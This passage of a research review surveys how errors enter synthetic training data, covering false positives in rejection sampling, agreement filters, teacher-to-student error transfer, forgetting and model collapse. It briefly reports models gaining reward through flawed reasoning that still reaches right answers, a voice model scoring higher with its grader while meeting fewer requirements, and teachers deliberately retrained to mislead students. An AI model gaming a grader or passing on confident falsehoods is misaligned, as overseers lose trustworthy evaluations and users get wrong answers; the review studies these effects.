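Increasing the number of attempts from 2 to 16 tripled the number of training pairs for Llama but made the trained model slightly worse. The Qwen models gained a little or nothing. With the training set fixed at 5,000 pairs, Llama's accuracy was 21.3% or 21.4% for every number of attempts, so the riskier pairs did no measurable harm. In a smaller test with Qwen3-0.6B, going from 2 to 16 attempts raised accuracy from 33.7% to 36.3% when the model answered without extended reasoning. More attempts clearly bring diminishing returns, but these results are weak evidence that the added false positives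 make a model worse at mathematics.

Rao and colleagues also point out that learning a rare solution requires a larger change to the model, even if the solution is right. Llama's output probabilities differed from those of the original model more than twice as much after training with 16 attempts as after training with two.

PACE replaces the search for a rare success with a correction:

1. The model makes two attempts at a problem.
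2. If one passes and one fails, they form a training pair. If both pass, the method drops the problem.
3. If both fail, the model sees a failed attempt and the reference answer, and writes a corrected solution.
4. The method removes the final answer from the correction and has the model complete it again from the reasoning alone. The correction survives only if this leads to the reference answer.
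5. The corrected solution and a failed attempt form the pair.

On Qwen3-4B, PACE came within 0.3 percentage points of the 16-attempt result in about a fifth of the processing time. Removing step 4 lowered Llama's accuracy from 22.2% to 21.0%. Showing the model the reference answer without its own failed attempt lowered accuracy to 18.0%, perhaps because the model then tended to invent a justification for the answer.

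When Rao and colleagues replaced 20% of the reference answers with 0, limiting the number of attempts kept out errors but did not by itself produce a better model. With 16 attempts, Llama found a solution that matched the false reference in 28.1% of cases, compared with 4.3% for two attempts and 4.9% for PACE. But after four rounds, the two-attempt model was the least accurate, at 12.7%, compared with 19.1% for 16 attempts and 20.4% for PACE. Rao and colleagues think two attempts produced too little useful training data.

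### Right answers with false reasoning

Final-answer checks don't cover the reasoning, which can be very poor. One problem in Rao and colleagues' data asked for 1/b, where b is the decimal part of √2. The reference answer was √2 + 1, or about 2.414. In one accepted attempt, Llama calculated 2.42, wrote several lines of random words, and then gave 2.414 as its answer. PACE's corrections have a milder form of this problem. In one, the model wrote 2b = a instead of 2b = −a but still gave the correct value of a.

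Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check solutions step by step. The reviewers looked for skipped steps, faulty logic, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts, and ignored slips that made no difference. Flawed solutions with right answers were more common on harder problems. General models also produced them more often than mathematical models did, and a mathematical model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower rate than Llama-3.1-70B. GPT-4o and two open models were poor at finding the flaws.

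Studies differ widely on how often right answers come from flawed reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), only 1 of 50 right answers to school-level word problems did. The paper explains that a model seldom reaches the right number by chance, but that lucky guesses matter much more when a question has only two or a few possible answers. On harder competition problems, *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that 20% to 40% of solutions with right answers had flawed reasoning. A model, Qwen3-32B, judged the reasoning, so these figures are less certain than figures based on human judgments.

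Another test of a solution is whether its reasoning reliably leads to its answer. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) describes an experiment in which models kept the first 90% of the reasoning from a correct solution and rewrote the rest. Some of the new endings were wrong, more often when the original solution was short. Many wrong solutions had been on the right path and came out right the second time. A filter that checks only the final answer therefore keeps some reasoning that worked by luck and discards some that was sound.

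Training on flawed solutions seems to help at first and hurt later, at least in reinforcement learning. Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by rewarding right final answers. Its accuracy rose steadily, but about 30% of its right answers had flawed reasoning throughout training. They suggest that shortcuts help a model reach right answers before it can write sound solutions, but that rewarding shortcuts after that point reinforces flawed reasoning. When they treated flawed solutions as failures, the model improved more slowly early on but ended with a higher score on a competition test. Their final method scores a sound solution 1, a flawed solution with the right answer 0, and a wrong answer −1.

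Training a model simply to imitate bad reasoning can do more damage, but later training may undo it. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on school mathematics solutions with planted errors. Some solutions had wrong reasoning and a right answer, some had right reasoning and a wrong answer, and some had both wrong. The model's chance of solving a problem within two tries was 43.61% after training on clean solutions, and averaged 13.80% when all the solutions were corrupted. That average covers all three kinds of corruption, so it does not isolate the effect of wrong reasoning with a right answer. Reinforcement learning with correct reference answers then raised the corrupted models to about 60%, level with a model first trained on clean data.

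That recovery was possible because a model rewarded for correct attempts can work out arithmetic for itself, which it can't do with an obscure fact.

### Keeping answers on which samples agree

Without reference answers, developers can keep only the questions on which most samples agree, which works if the model's mistakes vary.

Suppose a model gives the correct founding year of a town in 30% of its attempts, and the filter requires at least six of eight attempts to agree. If the wrong answers are split evenly among seven years, only about 1% of such questions pass, and nearly 99% of those have the correct year. If every wrong answer is 1874, the model is still correct in 30% of its attempts, but more than half of the questions pass, and 98% of those have the wrong year.

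Deng and colleagues found both patterns when they sampled solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. They measured the variety of wrong answers by their entropy, which is zero if the model always gives the same wrong answer and rises as the wrong answers vary more. The model seldom failed on some problems, and its wrong answers to them varied, but on others it failed often and gave the same wrong answer nearly every time. An agreement filter would pass many errors from the second kind of problem, and requiring more samples to agree would not reliably remove them.

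Wang and Zhu (2026) report a more encouraging figure in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*. They cut off solutions partway through and had the model write eight continuations from that point. Across five model configurations and two sets of mathematics and science questions, 63 of the 2,912 cases with high agreement (2.2%) had a wrong answer. Each case is one model's work on one problem, so the same problem can count several times. In the wrong cases, agreement tended to be lower early in the solution and to fluctuate more later. A filter based on this pattern removed 74% of the wrong cases and kept 89% of the right ones, which would lower the error rate to about 0.6%.

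A factual dataset would probably do worse, for two reasons. The models already answered 74% to 96% of these questions correctly in a single attempt, so there were relatively few errors to catch. Wang and Zhu also define their agreement score as the share of continuations that are correct, which a developer cannot calculate without reference answers. They were studying when a model can stop reasoning early, not how to filter training data.

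### Exact checks

Rejection sampling works very well when the check accepts no wrong answers. With ψ at zero, Bayes' rule gives an error rate of zero for hard and easy questions alike, and extra attempts can only add right answers. Stroebl and colleagues give the example of proof checkers, programs that verify each step of a proof written in a formal language. If the checker rejects a valid proof, the developer can sample again. The remaining risk is that the formal statement is a poor translation of the original problem, and Wang and colleagues note that such translation is still difficult.

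Allowing more attempts can raise a model's score substantially. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software repairs. It solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each and 56% with 250, when the best single-attempt result by any system was 43%. But tests decided which repairs counted, and the HumanEval results show that a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) says that "correct" always means correct according to a particular check, and recommends that developers publish the check's version, rules and known failures along with the data.

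Even an imperfect objective check can be a better guide than a grader's opinion. In *Never Stop Thinking*, Li and Shi (2026) trained voice assistants to reason while listening and speaking. Models trained on a grader's scores scored higher with that grader, but they met fewer requirements on a fixed list when they reasoned than when they did not. Training against checkable goals reversed this, and the best version raised task completion from 48% to 73%. But an exact check does not protect abilities it doesn't measure. When Li and Shi filtered for correct and brief responses, the models got worse at tasks that needed several tool calls in a row.

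### What carries over to open factual questions

Nearly all of these results come from mathematics and code. Rao and colleagues also tested their Llama models on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The models scored 37.7% before training, 38.8% after training with two attempts, and 37.9% after training with eight. These differences are small and the training data was mathematical, so they are little evidence about factual datasets.

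Bayes' rule applies to any subject. If a developer keeps sampling until a grader accepts an answer, a larger share of the accepted answers will be wrong for obscure towns than for famous cities, just as a larger share was wrong for hard problems in the example. The details depend on what the grader can compare the answer with.

If the reference is correct, an accepted date will be right however many attempts it took, but the rest of the text may still contain errors. In mathematics, a false step usually leads to a wrong answer, so a right answer is some evidence that the steps are sound. A right founding date is hardly any evidence that a claim about the town's mill is true, because an error about the mill doesn't affect the date. Multiple-choice questions make this worse because a model that guesses among four dates has a 99% chance of passing at least once in 16 attempts, and whatever explanation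 it invented for the right date then enters the training set.

When the grader has no reference answer and has learned a false date, extra attempts can do more harm than the formula suggests. Suppose the correct date is 1847, but the grader accepts only 1874. The generator writes 1847 in 90% of its attempts and 1874 in 10%. The grader rejects every correct answer, and the chance that the wrong date enters the dataset rises from 19% with two attempts to 81% with 16.

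## Errors passed from teacher to student

Self-Instruct and much of distillation have no reference answers, so the student trains on any of the teacher's mistakes that the filter misses. When the teacher rewrites an existing page, it has a source to work from, but how much this helps varies widely with the generator. The effect of these errors on the student is harder to trace, because some of the harm that false training data appears to cause also occurs when every item is true.

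### Answers without a source

The Self-Instruct paper (2022) includes an early count of errors in synthetic training data. GPT-3 wrote about 52,000 instructions with example answers, and one author checked 200 instructions with one example each. Of the instructions, 92% described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were correct and acceptable. The other 42% included unhelpful and badly formatted answers, so the rate of factual errors was below 42%. Training on this data still made GPT-3 much better at following instructions, probably because even a wrong answer can show what form an answer should take.

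AlpaGasus (2023) applied a model-graded filter to Alpaca, a similar set of 52,000 examples that a later OpenAI model had written using a version of Self-Instruct. ChatGPT scored each answer from 0 to 5 for accuracy, without a source to check it against, and the filter kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, a model trained on those examples beat one trained on the full set. These comparisons measured how useful the data was for training, not how many errors remained in it. If no more than 42% of Alpaca's answers were wrong, the filter discarded at least 69% of the correct ones.

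In *Self-Verified Distillation*, one model is teacher, grader and student. It answers questions that have no reference answers and puts each answer through three checks:

1. **Cycle consistency.** The model infers the question from the answer, then judges whether its guess matches the original question.
2. **Factuality.** The model looks for errors of fact and logic.
3. **Correctness.** The model judges whether the answer is right.

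The strictest version runs each of the three checks five times and keeps an answer only if all 15 verdicts are favorable. If the verdicts were independent and each had a 40% chance of favoring a wrong answer, about one wrong answer in a million would survive. But all 15 come from one model, and a false date that it has learned would probably pass every time, since the model could still recover the question from the answer. Repetition also removes right answers. If each verdict independently had a 95% chance of favoring a right answer, only 46% of right answers would pass all 15. The researchers found that strict checking worked best with several answers per question, because otherwise too few survived.

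Self-grading helped with reasoning. With eight answers per question and the strictest checks, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 59.3% to 69.3% on one mathematics competition and from 39.3% to 46.0% on another. The average gain was 8.4 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for a filter that only checked, five times, whether the answer was correct. The 16.7-point gain reported in the paper's abstract is the sum for the two competitions. In programming, training on unfiltered answers made the model worse, while training on filtered ones improved it.

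The evidence on factual accuracy is much weaker. The main experiments did not test factual recall or count the wrong answers that passed. Scores rose on two sets of difficult questions, from 50.8% to 60.4% on GPQA Diamond, which covers science, and from 8.5% to 10.0% on Humanity's Last Exam. Those questions require reasoning as well as knowledge, so better reasoning could explain the gains. Since the model wrote all the answers itself, training could not teach it a founding date it had never seen, but it could make the model more confident in a date it had learned wrongly. The researchers list greater confidence in flawed reasoning among the method's risks.

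### Errors in text written from sources

Some methods use the source document only as a starting point. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on web text, then on pairs of related documents so that it could read one and write another like it. One source was a forum post about San Diego coffeehouses that said Café Lestat had good coffee but average baristas. A document generated from it called the café a stand-out with amazing baristas. It also claimed that the city had just under 100 coffee shops, almost half of them on one avenue.

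A language model checked three samples of 10,000 documents each for factual errors, without reference text. It found errors in 15.1% of synthetic documents from a generator trained on 10 billion tokens of web text, 8.7% of those from a generator trained on 50 billion, and 1.8% of real web documents. About a third of the documents in each sample contained only claims that nobody could check, such as opinions and private matters. Among the rest, the error rates were 23%, 13% and 2.6%, respectively.

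The judge had to rely on memory, so it probably missed many small errors in all three samples. The gap in error rates between synthetic and real text is better evidence than the rates alone, although a small model's mistakes may be unusually easy to notice. The only filter applied to the finished documents removed repetitive text, so the 15.1% is close to an unfiltered error rate.

Even so, the synthetic text helped the student. In the smaller experiment, the student answered 25.9% of TriviaQA's trivia questions correctly after training on a mix of synthetic and real documents, compared with 22.5% after training on repeated real documents. In the larger experiment, the gain was only 0.25 points. Most claims in the synthetic text were presumably true, and seeing facts in new contexts may help a model recall them. One could not tell from the benchmark which false claims the student had also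 learned.

Models, especially small ones, don't always produce a close rewrite when prompted for one. In the SynPro paper, *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, a model with 1 billion parameters turned 1,000 web documents into question-and-answer pairs and similar formats. Of its outputs, 34.8% were faithful, 57.0% had an answer that was incorrect or unsupported by the source, and the remaining 8.2% had a question that strayed from the topic. Reinforcement learning with a reward for faithfulness raised the faithful share to 96.1%, compared with 55.0% for training without that reward.

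A small Qwen3 model, not a person, judged those outputs. It was trained on 10,000 labels from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and had a validation accuracy of 95%. The same model supplied the reward during training, so the generator may have learned to produce errors that the judge misses. In a separate count, the share of outputs that kept more than 80% of the names in the source rose from 62% to 76%, which suggests a real but smaller improvement.

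The benefit to the student was also uneven. A student with 400 million parameters averaged 50.3% on nine benchmarks with the faithfulness reward and 48.5% without it. Removing the reward lowered scores most on commonsense questions but slightly raised them on two of the three knowledge tests. These results support faithful rewriting in general but are weak evidence that it improves the student's factual knowledge.

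### Long documents and missing details

Larger generators can be much more faithful, but they still drop details from long texts. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) had three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters rewrite 4.6 million hospital notes. Gemini-2.5 split a small sample of the notes into more than 10,000 separate claims and compared the original and rewritten versions. In the table, precision is the share of claims in the rewritten note that the original supports, and recall is the share of the original's claims that remain in the rewritten note. Long notes had more than 2,000 words.

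| Generator and method | Precision | Recall | Claims per new note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all notes, rewritten whole | 90.3% | 58.7% | 68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, long notes, rewritten whole | 90.4% | 30.9% | 101 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, long notes, in chunks | 86.8% | 79.4% | 297 |
| Mistral-7B, all notes, rewritten whole | 97.2% | 81.2% | 105 |
| Mistral-7B, long notes, rewritten whole | 95.9% | 71.9% | 186 |
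| Mistral-7B, long notes, in chunks | 93.8% | 77.9% | 251 |

Splitting a long note into chunks of about 150 words preserved more of it but added more errors. At these rates, a long note would contain about 10 unsupported claims if Llama rewrote it whole and about 39 if Llama rewrote it in chunks. Liu and colleagues explain that a generator may guess at context that is in another chunk. A filter that rejected any note with an unsupported claim would discard nearly all of the long ones.

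One of the researchers also sorted a sample of the errors by type and found that the most common was misreading the clinical context. The generators also confused past events with current ones, mistook blood pressure readings for breathing rates, and invented names and dates where the hospital records had blanks to protect privacy.

The missing details also affected later models. Classifiers that predicted deaths and readmissions did about as well with rewritten notes as with the originals. But choosing among about 8,000 diagnosis and procedure codes depends on fine details, as many factual questions do, and on that task F1 fell by 4–10% with notes rewritten whole. Rewriting the notes in chunks recovered much of the loss.

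Generators can also check facts before writing. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS*, describe a Tencent system that extracts individual facts from Wikipedia articles, checks each against its source passage, and then writes text about it. The researchers checked 500 articles by hand and found that 94.1% of the extracted facts were correct and that the system had extracted 87.6% of the facts present. These figures exclude any mistakes the model made when turning the facts into prose. One model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, extracted, checked and rewrote the facts, so it could easily repeat a misreading at every step. A 5.9% error rate across all 312.7 million extracted facts would mean about 18 million wrong ones, though the system's check may have removed some.

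Wang and colleagues also examined 200 facts that ordinary rewriting had left out. These often concerned minor people and places or came from rows in tables, and the rewrites often reduced exact dates to a year. When the training text covered more of these facts, a 7-billion-parameter student improved from 23.1% to 29.8% on PopQA, a test that includes many obscure facts. Two standard rewriting methods, with the same articles and training budget, reached 25.7% and 26.4%.

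### What students learn from grounded text

A student model can make factual errors even when the text it learned from was accurate. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a dataset of almost 80 billion tokens that researchers at the company Pleias and several universities generated mainly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. The pipeline wrote roughly 100 questions for each selected passage and gave the generator the passage when it answered them. The researchers then trained several models on SYNTH alone and asked each one about the subjects of 500 of the articles. DeepSeek-V3.2 split the answers into claims and compared the claims with the articles.

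A SYNTH model with 600 million parameters got 79.3% of the claims that the articles could confirm or contradict right. Qwen3-0.6B, which trained on more than 200 times as much text, got 65.7% right. The largest SYNTH model scored 81.7%, slightly below two web-trained models of similar design (82.6% and 82.9%), although the paper's text claims that SYNTH models have the best precision in every size class. The test favors SYNTH because the questions were about subjects its training had emphasized.

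These figures measure errors in the models' output, not in SYNTH, so they cannot show how many false claims the pipeline let through. Some of the students' mistakes may come from bad training items, and others from true passages that the models learned imperfectly. On subjects outside the chosen articles, the largest model's precision fell to 62%, compared with 81% for OLMoE, one of the web-trained models. Text based on reliable sources therefore seems to improve accuracy mainly on the facts in those sources.

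### How readily a student learns a false claim

Fine-tuning can teach a model almost any simple claim, at least if the claim is repeated several times. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts that were new to it, and it learned 94.6% of them. They also trained it on up to a million invented facts, such as that a fictional place called Bergadena is in Greece, and it learned all of them. Standard training rewards a model for reproducing its training text, true or not. If a filter lets through a false founding date for Ashby Falls, such as 1874, nothing in this training distinguishes it from a correct date that is also new to the student.

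The results may differ when the student already knows the right date or sees both dates in training. None of these experiments varies how often a single false claim appears, or how often the correct version appears beside it. The experiment with invented places varied only the number of different facts. Wang and colleagues found evidence that stating a true fact in several ways helps a student learn it, and the same is probably true of false ones. If so, when a page is rewritten ten times, the student would be more likely to learn an error that appears in every version, while an error in only one version would compete with nine correct statements.

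Developers can limit the facts a model learns from fine-tuning by updating only some of its layers. A transformer, the standard design for language models, has attention layers, which move information between words, and feed-forward layers, which seem to store many facts. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention layers, the model learned the question-and-answer format but just 1% of the new facts. This method would probably keep out most false claims, but it would block true ones too, so it suits data meant to teach a format or style rather than facts.

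### Forgetting caused by true facts

Learning new facts can make a student worse at questions it used to answer correctly, even if all the new facts are true. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 true facts it already knew and 8,000 it did not. They tested it on other facts it had known before training. Accuracy on these rose to 93% while the model was learning the format of the questions, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed high and ended at 95.8%. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, behaved similarly.

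The new facts seem to interfere with old facts about similar subjects. To test this, Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on which countries 10,000 invented places were in. Some names combined parts of real city names, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee", and two other sets were in between. Before training, the researchers measured how similar the model's internal representations of the names were to those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means two representations point in the same direction.

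| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

With a million invented places, the loss was 39 points for city-like names and at most 4 for random identifiers. A shortage of storage space alone would not explain this difference, because both sets contained the same number of facts.

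Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified model of memory. Each subject has a representation k, called its key, and each possible answer y has a direction u_y. The model stores a fact by linking the key to the direction of the right answer. A training step on a new fact with answer a then changes the score of answer y for an older subject by

η⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

Here η is the learning rate, ū is the average direction of the answers the model currently predicts, and the angle brackets measure how closely two representations point in the same direction. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises Greece's score for Milan, because the keys of the two places overlap. The model forgets where Milan is if Greece's score exceeds Italy's. This is more likely when the model has learned many overlapping facts, or when the right answer's score was only slightly higher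 to begin with.

This account predicts the order of the results in the table but not their exact size. It also suggests a risk for datasets about obscure subjects. Training a student on thousands of correct founding dates for small towns could make it less accurate about similar towns, particularly if it had learned their dates only weakly. Checking every new date against an outside source would not prevent this.

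The same problem occurs with ordinary instruction data. Kaplan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca and tested it on facts it had known beforehand. They also tried self-distillation, which in their paper means penalizing the model for moving away from the predictions of a frozen earlier copy of itself. The training loss becomes

L = L_task + λL_distill

where L_task measures how well the model reproduces the training text, L_distill measures how far its predictions have moved from the frozen copy's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method neither generates new answers nor filters the old ones.

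| Training method | Preferred answers on AlpacaEval | Factual accuracy, compared with the peak | Factual accuracy, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50.5% | −7.4 points | −2.6 points |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | −1.7 points | +3.1 points |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | −0.9 points | +4.3 points |

AlpacaEval measures how well a model follows instructions, and the original model scored 38.8%. The 7.4-point drop is measured from the peak, the highest factual accuracy that any of the three runs reached, so it is much larger than the model's net loss from training. Alpaca also contains wrong answers, and this experiment does not separate their effect from that of new true facts. The controlled experiment used only true facts, so it avoids this problem. In that experiment, self-distillation reduced the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly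 as many new facts. Self-distillation protects what a student already knows, but there is no reason to expect it to stop the student from learning false claims.

### Learning to answer without knowing

A student may also learn to give confident answers when it should express uncertainty, even if every item in the dataset is correct. A teacher that has learned when settlers founded Ashby Falls can write a correct, confident answer. A student that has never seen the date learns it from that example, but may also learn to always answer such questions confidently.

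Kaplan and colleagues considered whether this explained the forgetting. If it were the main cause, any new facts should have done similar damage, yet the random identifiers did almost none, which is good evidence against it. But they tested only questions that the model had once answered correctly, so a student could still start guessing at questions it had never been able to answer.

SYNTH's developers tried to prevent such guessing by including questions that call for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer, which make up about a fifth of the total. Their largest model declined to answer 67% of questions about subjects outside the training articles, compared with 20% for subjects in those articles. OLMoE declined only 7%, but its web data covered more of the subjects, so fewer refusals were warranted. The developers did not report training a model without the refusals and hedges, so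 it is unclear how much these contributed to the result.

A related experiment tested the written reasoning in SYNTH, which marks individual claims as certain or uncertain. Retraining the 600-million-parameter model without the reasoning hardly changed its factual recall but lowered its TruthfulQA score by 9.1 points. The largest model's answers were also less accurate when the reasoning contained more marks of uncertainty than of confidence. Evidently, a student can learn something about when to hedge from its training text. A filter that scores answers for helpfulness could remove examples of hedging, because answers such as "I don't know" are seldom helpful.

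On-policy distillation, in which the teacher rates text that the student writes, can also mislead a student. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) compared how teachers rated a student's right and wrong answers to the same question. With a Qwen3-1.7B student and three larger Qwen3 teachers, the teacher favored the wrong answer in 32–37% of cases on commonsense questions, 47–50% on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, and 60–66% on SuperGPQA, which covers specialist knowledge. The largest teacher did worst on SuperGPQA. The ratings are summed over every word, so an answer's length may affect them as well as its content. Still, a teacher may push the student toward a wrong answer even when it would answer the question correctly itself.

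To see how bad the results could get, Zhan and colleagues retrained teachers to make them harder to learn from. The Qwen3-8B teacher kept its accuracy, but its student's score on commonsense questions fell from 74.4% to 26.3%. Students of the retrained teachers often gave fluent, confident and false answers to questions they had answered correctly before distillation, especially questions that required recalling a fact. The researchers found these cases by hand and with help from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They suspect that the teacher learned to guess during its own reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, and that the student then learned to guess from the teacher.

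Those teachers were deliberately harmful, so the collapse is weak evidence of how often ordinary distillation causes overconfidence. Retraining a teacher in the opposite direction gives more useful evidence. When Zhan and colleagues brought the Qwen3-8B teacher's predictions closer to those of a smaller model, the rate at which it favored wrong answers on MMLU-Pro fell from 47.6% to 36.6%. Its student scored 54.6% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 44.6% to 45.8% for students trained by three standard methods. The retrained teacher was also slightly more accurate, which may explain some of the student's gain.

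## What repeated training does to facts without a filter

A student model that has learned a false date may later write the next student's training data. Over many generations, this can make models steadily worse, a decline researchers call model collapse. The best-known experiments used no filter, so they show how much damage a filter would have to prevent.

The term covers three problems, which can occur separately:

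- Rare content disappears. Models stop mentioning Ashby Falls, although what they write about larger towns may still be true.
- The average drifts. If a region's mill towns date from 1850 on average, later models might put the average at 1860.
- Answers become less accurate but stay fluent. A model still answers a question about Ashby Falls in a neat sentence, but gives the date as 1874.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes an early stage in which models lose information about rare content. In a late stage, their output has little in common with the original data and usually varies much less.

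### How sampling loses rare facts

Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions the town of Ashby Falls, and a model that has learned the proportions in its training data perfectly writes 1,000 new texts. The chance that none of them mentions the town is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. If none does, a model trained only on those texts cannot learn that the town exists. If this process repeats, the chance that the town has disappeared after ten generations is about 84%. For a city that appears in 10 of the original 1,000 texts, the chance is about 1 in 23,000 after one generation and 18% after ten.

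Sampling also changes the balance between true and false versions of a fact. Suppose ten texts give a town's founding date, eight of them as 1847 and two as 1874, and each generation writes ten new texts by copying dates at random from the last ten. Eventually all ten will agree, after roughly ten generations on average. Shumailov and colleagues show that the chance of ending with a given version equals its original share, so there is a 20% chance that every text will give 1874. Across many such towns, about 20% of dates would still be wrong, but the errors would now fill every text about a fifth of the towns. A filter that looks for agreement between samples would pass them all.

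Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, tested how much of the loss comes from sampling alone. The models were simple, choosing each word mainly from the two words before it, and the first generation trained on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* or on *Moby-Dick*. After 12 generations in which models trained only on their predecessors' output, the training text had lost about four fifths of its rare words. A calculation based only on sampling predicted the share remaining to within 3 percentage points throughout. When new human text made up 10% of each Darwin training set, 49% of the rare words remained. The human text alone would have supplied only 15%, so the unfiltered copies preserved many words that the new text lacked. The models wrote near-gibberish by the end, so the results apply to vocabulary, not facts.

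The average drifts for a similar reason. Suppose the founding years of a region's towns average 1850 with a standard deviation of 20 years, and each model estimates both numbers from 100 samples of its predecessor's output. The estimated average typically moves by about 2 years per generation (20/√100). Nothing corrects these shifts, so after 25 generations the estimate would typically be about 10 years off. The estimated spread also shrinks toward zero in the long run.

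A single error score may not show whether the average has wandered or the spread has shrunk, losing rare values. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, note that in this kind of model the expected distance from the original data grows without limit because the average wanders, not because rare values vanish. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* (2026) measures lost information instead and finds that the wandering average and the shrinking spread contribute equally to the loss.

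### Replacing the original data or keeping it

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. The fine-tuned model then read each 64-token passage and wrote the next 64 tokens, which produced a synthetic dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, and so on for nine generations. Later models became clearly worse at predicting real Wikipedia text when no original text was retained, but only slightly worse when each generation's training included a random 10% of the original text.

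One of the samples published by Shumailov and colleagues continues a passage about medieval church towers. The first model, trained only on human text, described an 18th-century church that "dates from the late 19th century", so there were factual errors before the cycle began. By the ninth generation, the model was listing jackrabbits by tail color. The researchers did not count factual errors, so their result is evidence about the quality and variety of the text, not its accuracy.

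Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers rarely throw away their old data. They compared two policies: replacing each dataset with the newest model's output, and adding that output to everything collected so far. For linear regression they could calculate the effect exactly. If the first model's expected error is C, the error of the nth model is

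- nC if new data replaces old data
- C(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) if data accumulates

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten models, the error is 10C with replacement and 1.55C with accumulation. Accumulation keeps the error smaller because the nth dataset makes up only 1/n of the total, so its effect on the squared error shrinks as 1/n².

This bound assumes that each generation's errors are random and tend to cancel out. A generator that always gives 1874 makes the same mistake every time. In the same equations, if every synthetic dataset shifted the answer by b in one direction, the total shift after n models would be b(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n). This is 1.9b after 10 models and 4.2b after 100, and it grows without limit. If each new dataset replaced the old data, the shifts would be 9b and 99b. Keeping the old data slows the growth of a repeated mistake but does not stop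 it.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on short children's stories. The models became worse at predicting held-out stories when synthetic data replaced the originals, but not when it accumulated alongside them. Extra data alone does not explain the difference, because models also got worse, though more slowly, when a purely synthetic dataset grew to the same size. The "original" stories were themselves generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and such stories contain few facts to get wrong. In a parallel experiment with pictures of faces, accumulation kept the main differences between faces, but the models stopped producing details such as glasses, so models can lose rare content even when average error is bounded.

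### The dispute over how serious collapse is

Schaeffer and colleagues examined 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of the term, ranging from any increase in error on real data to the appearance of invented content. Researchers can therefore interpret the same result in opposite ways. When an image model's error doubled over five generations and then leveled off, the team that ran the experiment called it collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse. Shumailov and colleagues' language model results can also be interpreted either way. In an early version of that experiment, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose at first and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above its starting point.

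In their 2026 conference paper, *Multiple Definitions & Unrealistic Assumptions of Model Collapse*, Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the catastrophic forecasts depend on the unrealistic assumption that developers delete all their data after each generation. In practice, developers keep real text, add more of it and improve their filters. The researchers still consider the loss of rare content a real threat, but its size is unknown.

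They also estimate how long total collapse would take. In the sampling model, the expected number of generations before only one output remains is proportional to the dataset's size times its entropy, a measure of its variety. For text on the scale of the web, that would be trillions of generations. The estimate is good evidence against predictions that models will become useless, but a single fact can disappear much sooner, as the one about Ashby Falls had a 37% chance of vanishing in one generation.

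Their argument is about pre-training, where real text is plentiful. It is weaker for post-training methods such as Self-Verified Distillation, in which a model trains on its own answers, and for subjects with little real text to keep. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) accepts that models may stabilize if they have enough real data, but argues that collapse still threatens communities whose languages have little training text. Small towns probably face a similar threat, even in English.

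### Fluent answers that become wrong

Few of these experiments tested whether models still gave correct answers to factual questions. *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs* (Keisha, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Gemma 3 1B, Google's one-billion-parameter model. In each generation, the researchers trained the model briefly on short Wikipedia passages, of which the previous model had written 25%, 50% or 100%. They then asked it 100 questions from each of five MMLU subjects: global facts, world religions, geography, US history and world history. The questions were multiple-choice, so the model had to recognize the right answer rather than recall it unaided.

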